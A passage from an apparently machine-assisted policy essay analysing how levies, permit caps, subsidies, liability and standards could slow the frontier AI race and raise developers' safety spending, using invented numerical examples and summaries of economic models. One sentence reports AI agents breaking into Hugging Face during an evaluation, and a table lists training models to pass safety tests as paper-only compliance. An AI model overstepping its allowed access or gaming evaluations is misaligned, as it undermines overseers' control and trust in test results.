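At a levy rate of t, total race spending is 56/(1 + t), so cutting it to 12 requires a levy of 367 percent. A 75 percent windfall tax without deductions also cuts spending to 12, but it doubles the risk of disaster to 25 percent.

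These results assume the tax office can tell racing from safety work. If it can't, and charges the levy on both, the last unit of safety must also earn 2. Developers then stop at about 4.7 units of safety, and the risk of disaster rises to 17.7 percent, about five percentage points higher than under the narrower levy. Race spending is only slightly lower, at 26.3.

A levy on all computing that doubles developers' costs has the same effect on racing and safety as a 50 percent windfall tax without deductions, because both halve the prize relative to costs. A government that already has such a windfall tax therefore gains no new control over racing and safety by adding the levy.

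### When dearer computing makes AI safer

In the example, safety depends only on safety spending. If more capable models are harder to make safe, a levy on all computing could reduce risk by making models less capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this happens. Their developers buy computing and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

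p = B × (performance computing)^β

s = A × (safety computing)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive computing is. The exponents α and β show how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

When computing becomes more expensive, developers buy less for both purposes. Multiplying both amounts by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ), so cutting both raises safety only if θβ > α. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for identical developers and found that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β, which is the same condition.

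Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 7 to 1, which means a 12.5 percent risk of disaster. If developers halve both kinds of computing, the risk rises to 16.8 percent when θ is 0, stays the same when θ is 1, and falls to 9.2 percent when θ is 2.

No reliable estimate of θ exists for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how safety improves with computing much less than how performance does. They think θ could be low or even negative for products such as self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe. A levy on performance computing alone is less risky because it doesn't make safety work more expensive. As long as θ isn't negative, lower performance leaves safety work at least as effective as before.

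*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

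In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster at arrival depends on whether the race is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on capabilities. In a more crowded race, extra resources increase the risk.

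By contrast, a levy that drains resources from the industry always delays AGI. In a crowded race it makes AGI safer when it arrives, but with few firms it makes AGI more dangerous. The frontier has only a handful of developers, so the government can't assume that such a levy would reduce risk. The number of firms at which the effect on safety reverses depends on how likely and how harmful firms think a disaster would be, which an outsider can't easily observe.

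The two-developer example behaves like the case with few firms. Suppose each developer has a fixed budget of 35 and a levy on all spending halves what it can buy. Each then puts 12.9 into racing and 4.6 into safety. Total race spending falls from 56 to 25.8, but the risk rises to 17.8 percent. The government could avoid most of this increase by charging only for racing and returning the revenue in equal lump sums, which would keep racing expensive without making developers poorer.

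### A price or a limit

A government could also cap racing directly. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared a tax with a quantity limit for a government that must choose before it knows how much firms will gain from the harmful activity. A tax fixes the price but leaves the amount uncertain, whereas a limit fixes the amount.

Weitzman's test compares two slopes. One, b, is how fast the harm from an additional unit rises as the total grows. The other, c, is how fast the benefit of an additional unit falls. In the simplest case,

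advantage of the tax = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the government's error about the benefit. If harm is steeper than benefit, the limit is better. Greater uncertainty makes the choice more important but doesn't change which instrument wins.

In another invented example, an additional unit of pace is worth either 24 − x or 16 − x, with equal probability, where x is the current pace. The government wants a pace of about 10, so it considers a levy of 10 per unit and a cap of 10 units.

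| Harm from an additional unit | Best pace | Pace under levy | Pace under cap | Average loss, levy | Average loss, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 14 or 6 | 14 or 6 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 3x − 20 | 11 or 9 | 14 or 6 | 10 | 18 | 2 |

If each increase in speed adds the same amount of harm, developers should go faster when speed is worth more, and the levy allows this. But if harm rises steeply with speed, letting them go faster does much more damage. If AI becomes much more dangerous beyond a certain pace, the government should set a cap just below that pace.

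*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race with a danger point of this kind. Two firms develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. There is no risk of disaster until the leading firm's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can handle. Above that threshold the risk rises with the distance, but each further step adds no more risk than the one before. The case for a cap is therefore strongest when the industry is near the threshold, since the harm curve may be much flatter far above it.

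Climate economics shows how the test can favour a tax. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, find that a price on greenhouse gases produces several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Climate damage depends on the stock of gas in the atmosphere, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm done by the next tonne. AI risk may also depend on accumulated capability, but the comparison is weak if a single year adds much of the total.

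Kaplow and Shavell (2002, *American Law and Economics Review*) object that Weitzman's argument for limits assumes a fixed tax rate. A tax whose rate follows the harm does better than either a fixed tax or a limit. In the steep case, a levy of 3x − 20 on each additional unit would lead developers to choose exactly 11 or 9. But x is the pace of the whole industry, so each developer's levy rate would depend on what its rivals did. The government would also need to know the harm curve in detail, whereas a cap requires only a reasonable guess about where the curve becomes steep.

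The standard test understates the case for a cap on racing because it counts whatever firms gain from the activity as a gain to society, when much of what a developer gains from speed comes at its rivals' expense. If the prize turns out to be larger than expected, developers will race harder under a levy, even though society may gain nothing from the extra speed. In the two-developer example, doubling the prize raises race spending under the 100 percent levy from 28 to 58, while a cap would hold it at 28.

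In Gan's model of three competing developers, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.075 comes from the chance of taking the prize from a rival. Developers acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. Gan chose the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate the effect of rivalry but don't measure it.

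### Permits and the number of developers

A cap can make developers richer. If the government limits each of the two invented developers to 14 units of race spending without charging them, the race slows as much as under the 100 percent levy, but each developer's profit rises from 21 to 35. Trent's complaint that slowing the frontier protects the firms already there applies well here. The government could instead auction permits for 28 units of spending. At a price of 1 per unit, the auction would raise 28 and leave each developer with a profit of 21, as the levy does.

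Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for computing used in high-stakes training runs. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Regulators could use this adjustment, alongside the cap, to pursue the safety target. Christoph cites the European carbon market as a precedent. It began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent.

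Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a more ambitious version. Governments auction tradable permits to build computing capacity and robots, then pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox describe the aim as limiting growth to one doubling a year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that such a charge would be harder for companies to evade than a tax on existing capital, because they would have to pay before they build. But a cap on all computing also restricts customer services and safety work, so it is a poor substitute for a cap on capabilities research.

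Trading also lets a developer remove its rival from the race by buying the rival's permits, a problem that carbon markets mostly avoid. With 14 free permits each, the two developers expect to make 70 between them. A sole developer that owned all the permits would barely need to race and could make about 106, so it could pay its rival to leave and still make more than by competing. The government would have to limit how many permits one company can hold, unless it wanted fewer developers.

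The next table shows what happens when more developers join the two-developer example, alongside Gan's results. Gan models the "takeoff", the period from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything.

| Developers | Race spending (example) | Disaster risk (example) | Takeoff in months (Gan) | Catastrophe risk (Gan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 12.5% | 27.7 | 53% |
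| 3 | 72 | 15.3% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 79 | 17.7% | 14.6 | 81% |

Race spending and risk rise with the number of developers in both models. In the example, they rise because each developer has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to protect the prize. Gan assumes that adding a developer doesn't by itself add to the industry's risk at a given research share. When he drops that assumption, developers may slow down as more of them join, but the total risk still rises.

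A government could limit the number of developers through licences or by allowing mergers. In the example, a sole developer spends almost nothing on racing and 10.3 on safety, and the risk of disaster falls to 8.8 percent. But that developer keeps the whole market, so customers lose the benefit of competition and there is more rent to tax. A government also can't adjust the limit by small amounts, and it would struggle to restore a competitor it had closed. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain, which makes sense in the model but would be hard to defend to the companies left out.

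Auctioned permits for capabilities computing seem better than a levy if harm rises steeply with the amount of computing or if the size of the prize is very uncertain. A levy is easier to start with because it needs no auction or rules about who may hold permits, and a government could later combine the two.

### Races that continue at a loss

A shared catastrophe may do surprisingly little to slow a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two competitors deciding whether to deploy AGI. The winner gets an asset worth V if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. A failure costs both competitors D, regardless of which one deployed. The leader also pays a cost, I. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are:

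leading = πV − (1 − π)D − I

following = −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares them, and the competitor prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π. But leading is profitable only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

Suppose I is 100, D is 1,000 and π is 0.8. Competitors will deploy once V passes 125, although they expect to lose money until it reaches 375. At V = 200, leading is worth −140 and following is worth −200. If D doubles to 2,000, competitors expect to lose money until V reaches 625, but they still deploy once it passes 125.

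A levy that doubles I moves the two thresholds to 250 and 500. Competitors then wait longer, which is useful if safety research advances in the meantime. At V = 200, neither would deploy. But the loss-making range is as wide as before. The levy also has to fall on costs that a competitor can still avoid, because a levy already paid on training no longer affects a developer's decision to deploy.

A competitor that considers itself safer than its rival will hurry even more. If it believes its rival's AGI has only a 75 percent chance of being safe, it will deploy at 62.5 instead of 125, and a larger D makes it hurry more. Amodei and other AI executives have often justified competing by saying that someone less careful would otherwise lead.

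The two-developer example gives a milder result. Suppose a disaster costs each developer an additional 128, whoever causes it. Each raises safety spending from 7 to 10.3, and the risk falls to 8.8 percent, but race spending rises slightly, from 56 to 58, so fear of a shared disaster doesn't slow the race.

Tan's result also depends on each competitor expecting the other to deploy if it doesn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms both pause when they are only slightly above the safety threshold and race when far above it. The prospect of disaster can therefore restrain firms if pausing would prevent it.

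With the invented figures used above for Tan's model, if neither competitor deployed at V = 200, each would get zero, which is better than −140 or −200. Both would therefore benefit from a commitment that bound them equally. As an earlier draft, *The Suicide Region*, argues, a voluntary pause doesn't change the payoffs, so each side would still want to deploy first.

### Binding commitments

The two-developer example shows why developers might want a shared limit on race spending. If only one halves its spending from 28 to 14, its rival cuts only to about 26. The restrained developer's profit falls from 21 to 18.5, while its rival's rises to 40. If both halve their spending, each makes 35. The Harris School quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may support regulation because common limits relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety.

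The Harris School of Public Policy also reports that if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, but Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, a small act of restraint by one slows the others only if the prize is more than three times the value each company has without it. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

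A rule that binds all three developers does far more in Gan's model, lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. It does this by nearly stopping capabilities research, which gets only 0.06 percent of computing. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent. Gan took the starting risk of 75 percent from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and a lower starting risk would justify a looser rule.

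The industry's latest agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to safety controls and audits. The accord, agreed in September 2026, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects developers to keep racing as fast as before. In his model, even if a rule made every developer put 25 percent of its computing into safety, they would respond by putting the rest into capabilities research. The risk would fall to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if they also agreed on a pace.

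A binding commitment needs penalties and a way to check compliance. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of the computing used to train models and run finished ones among the things verification could confirm. But verification could do harm late in a race. Tan warns in an earlier draft that a competitor who sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. A commitment should therefore take effect well before anyone is close to winning, and should limit development as well as deployment.

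### Charge for research, not for tokens

A levy is easiest to apply to the computing used in large training runs, but this computing matters less than it used to. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), early rules focused on pre-training, the first and formerly dominant stage of building a language model. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the computing used to run models have since become relatively more important. Developers could also split a large run into smaller ones to stay below a threshold, as Christoph warns. A levy meant to slow the race should therefore cover all the computing a developer uses to advance capabilities, including experiments and the AI agents that help with its research.

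A token tax has almost the opposite base. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage charge on the tokens that final customers buy. Cloud companies would count the tokens, estimate them if counting failed, and inspect the model's internal workings as a last resort. Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would exempt business inputs to avoid discouraging AI development. They rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. A government trying to slow a race therefore has a reason to prefer the computing tax.

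A token tax could slow the race a little by shrinking the prize. If the two invented developers bore a 10 percent tax on everything the winner earned, race spending would fall from 56 to 50, but the risk of disaster would rise to 13.2 percent. The effect would be smaller if customers paid part of the tax. A developer might also respond to weaker sales by moving some of its chips from serving customers to research, which would speed up the race.

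The token tax would not cover models that developers never sell. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A developer that did so could use its best model to build the next one without paying the tax.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would encourage the sales that a token tax discourages. It proposes that developers use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. Developers couldn't train on customers' data, because they could otherwise use their customers to keep racing. They would also have to publish most of their safety work. A developer that passed off capabilities research as safety would then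 share its discoveries with rivals, so auditors wouldn't have to judge every project.

The group acknowledges that fixed percentages gain most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. The group also considers requiring developers to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That rule would slow later progress more. A cap or levy could have a similar effect if it became stricter as capabilities rose.

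### Better algorithms, relocation and foreign rivals

Developers can partly escape a charge on computing by using it more efficiently. If better algorithms double the progress the two developers get from each unit of race spending, they still spend 28 under the 100 percent levy but advance twice as fast. Restoring the original pace would take a levy of 300 percent, which would cut spending to 14. A cap on computing would also have to be halved.

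*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market-based system to reward efficiency, because greater efficiency would save energy and help smaller companies and academics compete. But a government trying to slow progress has to keep tightening its cap to offset efficiency gains. It could measure capabilities regularly and adjust the cap, although the Anthropic assessment showed how imprecise such measurements are. Applying the cap to experiments as well as training would also help, since developers need computing power to find better algorithms.

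Even without better algorithms, a modest cut in computing for capabilities research delays the takeoff only slightly. In Gan's model, halving that research's share of computing, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because total computing keeps growing and halving research computing cuts progress by less than half. If the model is roughly right, a levy that halved race spending would lengthen the takeoff by months rather than years.

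Developers might also move. If only one of the two hypothetical developers pays the 100 percent levy, it cuts its race spending from 28 to about 12, while its untaxed rival spends 25. Total race spending still falls from 56 to 37. But the taxed developer wins only about a third of the time, and its profit falls from 21 to 6. It could recover that 15 by moving somewhere without a levy.

The government could discourage relocation by charging its companies for the computing they use abroad and letting them sell in its market only if they pay. Large data centers are also slow to build and hard to hide. A company could still escape the charge by moving completely and giving up the domestic market, so the policy would be more reliable if other countries had similar rules. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests national rules based on computing,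 such as approval before training and reports on data center use, with an international agency to harmonize and monitor them. A stricter proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban AI development above a set amount of computing.

An exempt foreign rival could make the race more dangerous as well as harder to win. Jensen and colleagues find that giving one developer slightly cheaper computing can lower overall safety, unless safety is nearly independent of performance. Only a very large advantage reliably makes the outcome safer, because the favoured developer then no longer needs to worry about its competitor.

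Critics of a slowdown also fear that American developers would lose to China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. By these estimates, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. The group wants a slowdown, however, and a government that relied on its estimates would need good intelligence about Chinese progress.

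Slowing down might protect the American lead if developers used the time to improve their security. A developer gains very little from racing to a more powerful model if China can steal it. The group still thinks a purely national slowdown could last at most about a year, while an international agreement could last for years or even decades.

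## Choose an instrument that raises safety effort

A levy or cap on capabilities research can slow the race, but each developer still spends only enough on safety to protect its own prize. Governments have five main ways to raise safety spending. They can subsidize safety work, set a minimum standard, make developers pay for the harm they cause, charge a levy whose rate falls when a developer meets safety conditions, or fund safety research directly.

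| Instrument | What the government has to observe | Who pays | How a developer could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety subsidy | Spending on safety | Taxpayers | Relabel capabilities work as safety work |
| Minimum standard | Test results or safety practices | Developers and their customers | Train models to pass the tests, or write procedures that nobody follows |
| Liability | Harm, after it happens | Developers and their insurers | Put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |
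| Levy with a safety discount | Race spending and safety conditions | Developers, especially those that miss the discount | Meet the conditions only during inspections |
| Public research | The quality of the research | Taxpayers | Announce that it uses the results without applying them |

### A subsidy for the two developers

In the two-developer example, each developer spends q = 7 on safety and the risk of disaster is 12.5 percent. An extra unit of safety is worth 64/(1 + q)² to a developer with an even chance of winning. If the government covers 75 percent of safety spending, each developer pays 0.25 per unit instead of 1 and raises q to 15. The risk falls to 6.25 percent, and the two subsidies cost the government 22.5.

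The subsidy also speeds up the race a little. A safer prize is worth more, so its average value rises from 112 to 120 and total race spending rises from 56 to 60. Each developer's expected profit rises from 21 to about 26, so almost half of the subsidy becomes extra profit.

Before counting any harm to outsiders, the developers and the government together lose 12. The subsidy is therefore worthwhile only if a disaster would cause outsiders more than 192 in harm. If that harm is H and the government ignores the extra racing, the best subsidy rate is H/(128 + H), so a rate of 75 percent is right if H is 384, three times the prize. Nobody knows the real value of H, the same difficulty Jones faced in estimating how much society should spend.

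Actual proposals are smaller. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), suggests a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. If that credit applied to all safety spending in the example, the risk would fall only to 10.8 percent. But to avoid paying for work that developers would do anyway, ARI would credit only spending above the previous year's level. An extra dollar of safety spending would then earn 25 cents this year but raise next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the developer gains about 2 cents. A fixed baseline, such as average spending in the years before the law, would solve this problem.

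The larger danger is that developers would relabel race spending as safety work. If the two developers could do this with a fifth of their race spending, the 75 percent subsidy would raise total race spending to about 71 and cost the government 33. ARI would require developers to publish the research they claim the subsidy for, with security exceptions. A developer that passed off race research as safety work would then help its rivals by publishing it, as under the AI Futures Project's publication rule.

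Existing tax breaks can work against a safety subsidy. American companies already get a tax credit for research, including some payments for rented computing. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request to widen it. In the example, a 10 percent credit on both racing and safety raises race spending to 63 and lowers the risk only to 11.9 percent. Excluding capabilities research from the general credit would favor safety work without new public spending, although the tax office would again have to distinguish capabilities research from safety work.

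### Standards and liability

The government could instead require each developer to spend 15 on safety. The risk again falls to 6.25 percent and race spending rises to 60, but each developer's profit falls from 21 to 15. For a government that cares only about racing and safety, this standard and the subsidy count as one instrument. They differ in who pays, so they become separate instruments once the government also has a revenue target.

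A developer that secretly ignored the standard would make about 19 instead of 15. If auditors catch one cheat in five, the fine has to be more than 20 to make cheating unprofitable.

A real standard would probably specify test results or practices rather than spending, which is a poor guide to safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby calls for a federal authority that would test every frontier model before release, as other agencies do for aircraft and drugs. If its testers got a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, the developer could not release that model.

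Testing before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. A standard for frontier developers should therefore also cover how they test, store and use models inside the company.

Under liability, a court looks at the harm afterwards, so no test of the model is needed. Suppose a disaster does 384 of harm to outsiders and the developer responsible must pay for all of it. Each developer then spends 15 on safety, as it does with the subsidy. But winning is now worth only 96 on average, so total race spending falls to 48. Liability is therefore better than a subsidy or a standard in this example, because it makes developers safer and slows them down.

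Liability works only if developers can pay. If each could pay no more than 64 before going bankrupt, it would spend 8.8 on safety and the risk would be 10.2 percent. The worst disasters would ruin any company, and victims would also have to prove whose model was to blame. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents small enough for insurers to cover. Insurers have a reason to inspect developers before setting premiums because their own money is at stake, but they would probably still cap their cover well below the cost of a catastrophe. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants governments to support AI insurance markets and to use their own purchases to reward safe products.

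### Paying for a level of safety

A government can reward only the developers that reach a chosen level of safety, instead of paying for every dollar of safety work. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of joint research with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares three policies in a race model: a subsidy for safety spending, a subsidy for all spending by developers that an auditor certifies as safe, and a penalty for developers that fail the audit. The two policies that use an audit can produce more safety for less money than the safety-spending subsidy.

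The auditor has to certify the safety that a developer will reach after it gets the subsidy. If the government picked the developers that looked safest beforehand, those developers could put less effort into safety once they had the money, and their rivals might respond by taking more risks.

A levy with a safety discount applies this idea to race spending. Suppose the two developers face a 100 percent levy that drops to 50 percent for any developer that spends at least 15 on safety. Both choose the discount. Race spending falls from 56 to 40, the risk falls to 6.25 percent, and the government collects 20. The levy counts as two instruments because it has two rates.

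The discount has to be large enough to cover the cost of the extra safety work. If the discounted rate were 80 percent, both developers would pay the full levy and spend 7 on safety. Even a large discount gives a developer no reason to do more than the condition requires, so the government would need to tighten the condition as safety methods improve.

The effect of public research depends on what it produces. If the government gives each developer finished safety work worth 4 units, each cuts its own spending from 7 to 3 and the risk stays at 12.5 percent. If research instead makes each unit of safety work four times as effective, each developer cuts its spending to 3.75, but the risk falls to 6.25 percent. Public money is therefore better spent on developing new methods than on doing developers' routine testing for them. Foreign developers can also use published methods, even though domestic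 taxes and standards don't apply to them.

The next table compares policies that all reduce the risk of disaster to 6.25 percent.

| Policy | Total race spending | Safety spending (each) | Profit (each) | Government's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety subsidy of 75% | 60 | 15 | 26.3 | −22.5 |
| Minimum safety spending of 15 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Full liability for harm of 384 | 48 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
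| Race levy of 100%, or 50% with safety of 15 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Research that makes safety work four times as effective | 60 | 3.75 | 26.3 | Minus the cost of the research |

The discounted levy looks best here partly because the example assumes the government can measure both race spending and safety perfectly. Liability requires only that courts can measure harm and collect damages.

### Rules for the developer and for its customers

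Companies can also rely on each other's safety work. Many people use frontier models through products that other companies build on them, and both the model's developer and the product's maker can improve the product's safety. In Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech gives the example of an app that writes clinical notes. If the law sets a standard only for the app maker, the model's developer may do less safety work because it knows the app maker has to make up the difference.

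The product can even become less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show. In the simplest version of their model, the developer brings the technology to a safety level g and the app maker raises it to a. Revenue equals the final safety level, because customers value safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they have agreed to split revenue equally, their profits are:

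developer = a/2 − g²

app maker = a/2 − (a − g)²

Without regulation, each adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5 and each company makes 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the app maker to reach 0.49. If the developer does no safety work, the app maker has to add the whole 0.49 itself, and it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The developer gets half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost. That is more than it made before, so the developer does no safety work, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

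The rule changes what the developer gains from safety work. Without the rule, any safety the developer adds makes the final product safer and raises revenue. With the rule, a small amount of safety work saves the app maker money but leaves the product's safety at 0.49. The developer gets none of that saving because the companies have already agreed how to split the revenue.

If the two companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a drop of up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies a share, there is a weak minimum that lowers safety.

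Regulating both companies solves the problem. If the developer has to raise safety to 0.5 and the app maker has to raise it to 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the app maker would make more profit by raising safety only to 0.75. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation of themselves and their business partners.

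Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. The model has one AI provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider and the firms can each collect data to train the model to behave safely. More data means fewer accidents, which cost the firms money. Each firm has a preferred total, k, and adds whatever the provider hasn't supplied:

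firm's data = k − (provider's data)^ρ, or zero if that is negative

The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how useful the provider's data is for the firm's own task. Suppose k is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to the firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider collects 6,400, they are worth 80 and the firm adds only 20, so the total is still 100. A minimum makes the product safer only if it is above 100.

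Competing firms collect more safety data than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. When products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the cost of accidents falls in proportion to the amount of data, the formulas give an excess of 15 percent with two firms and 53 percent with five. But each of the five firms also earns less, so it collects 17 percent less data than each of the two. Adding competitors can therefore make products less safe. The excess is measured against industry profit, which leaves out harm to customers, so it doesn't show that firms collect more data than is best for the public.

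The provider tends to do less than would be best even for the industry, because it has to bargain with the firms for a share of the value of its work. If it gets half of the gain through subscriptions and ρ is again 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

Tsoy then compares ways of raising safety. Audits and fines need no government subsidy, but they reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, at public expense. Who should receive them depends on whether the firms are still adding their own data. If they are, a subsidy to the provider only leads it to do work that the firms would have done, whereas a subsidy to the firms raises the total. Once the provider does so much that the firms add nothing, only a subsidy to the provider helps.

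Tsoy attributes the disagreement about weak rules to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing and so gets part of the money that its safety work saves the firms. A government could examine real contracts to see which model fits them better. If developers charge standard prices that don't depend on how much safety work they save their customers, a weak rule that applies only to customers is more likely to backfire.

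Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that auditors catch every violation. A rule for app makers alone would be even less suitable for catastrophes, since a model can do serious damage before anyone has built an app on it.

### The tax code as a safety instrument

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, *SMU Law Review*, 2026) argues for using tax law because American policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist rules that would burden only American companies. It proposes a tax credit for safety research and tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

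Their evidence of underinvestment is that AI companies spend "tens to hundreds of times more" on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Anthropic's figures are near the bottom of that range, at about 16 to 1 if safety takes 6 percent of its research computing and capabilities take the rest. Arbel (2026) gives a worse example in *Catalytic Regulation*. OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing it had secured, and the team got 1 or 2 percent. That figure covers only one team, though, and computing is only part of safety work.

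Even an accurate ratio of race spending to safety spending doesn't determine how much a developer should spend on safety. In the two-developer example, the ratio is four to one. If a disaster would harm only the developers, their safety spending of 7 each is the right amount, and racing is the only problem. But each should spend about twice as much on safety if a disaster would also cause 384 of harm to outsiders.

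The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of such drugs. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed where they spent the next dollar, as a safety credit could do at an AI company. The comparison makes a credit look somewhat more effective than it should, because the act also gave each drug seven years of protection from competitors. Regulators can also count the patients with a disease and review a clinical trial, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether research has made AI safer. A TaxProf Blog review of an earlier draft reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favor capabilities.

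A company can collect the credit by relabeling some of the capabilities research it had already planned as safety research, and a larger credit makes this more profitable. Arbel expects little relabeling. He argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy. But relabeling doesn't require a company to divert anything. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel include attestations and audits to prevent it, and the credit's effectiveness would depend heavily on how well those worked. The credit would also have to be refundable to reach developers that owe no income tax.

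Arbel suggests giving customers a credit of perhaps 10 percent of the price of AI services that pass a safety certification. Suppose this credit adds 10 percent to the prize for either developer that spends at least 15 on safety. Both developers qualify, and the risk falls to 6.25 percent. The credit costs the government 12, compared with 22.5 for the subsidy, but race spending rises to 66 because the prize is larger. A customer credit would also reach foreign developers that sell in the United States, though it would not affect models that companies keep for internal use.

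Taking back tax benefits after a disaster is the weakest part of the plan. A developer that had spent 15 on safety would have to repay its subsidy of 11.25, while one that had spent nothing would repay nothing. In the example, this rule reduces safety spending from 15 to 14.95. It would be more useful as a penalty for false claims. The earlier draft also included tax surcharges for preventable safety failures. These surcharges work much like liability and would make careless developers pay. The draft would have used penalties to fund independent safety research, but a small, steady levy would be more dependable because penalties raise no money until something goes wrong.

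The strongest argument for tax incentives is political. Congress can pass a tax bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, as Faivre and Cen point out. Arbel also sees the incentives as groundwork for tougher rules. If subsidized research establishes good safety practices, courts can treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care when someone sues a developer for negligence. A government could therefore begin with a tax credit and rely more on liability later.

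### Tests that models can recognize

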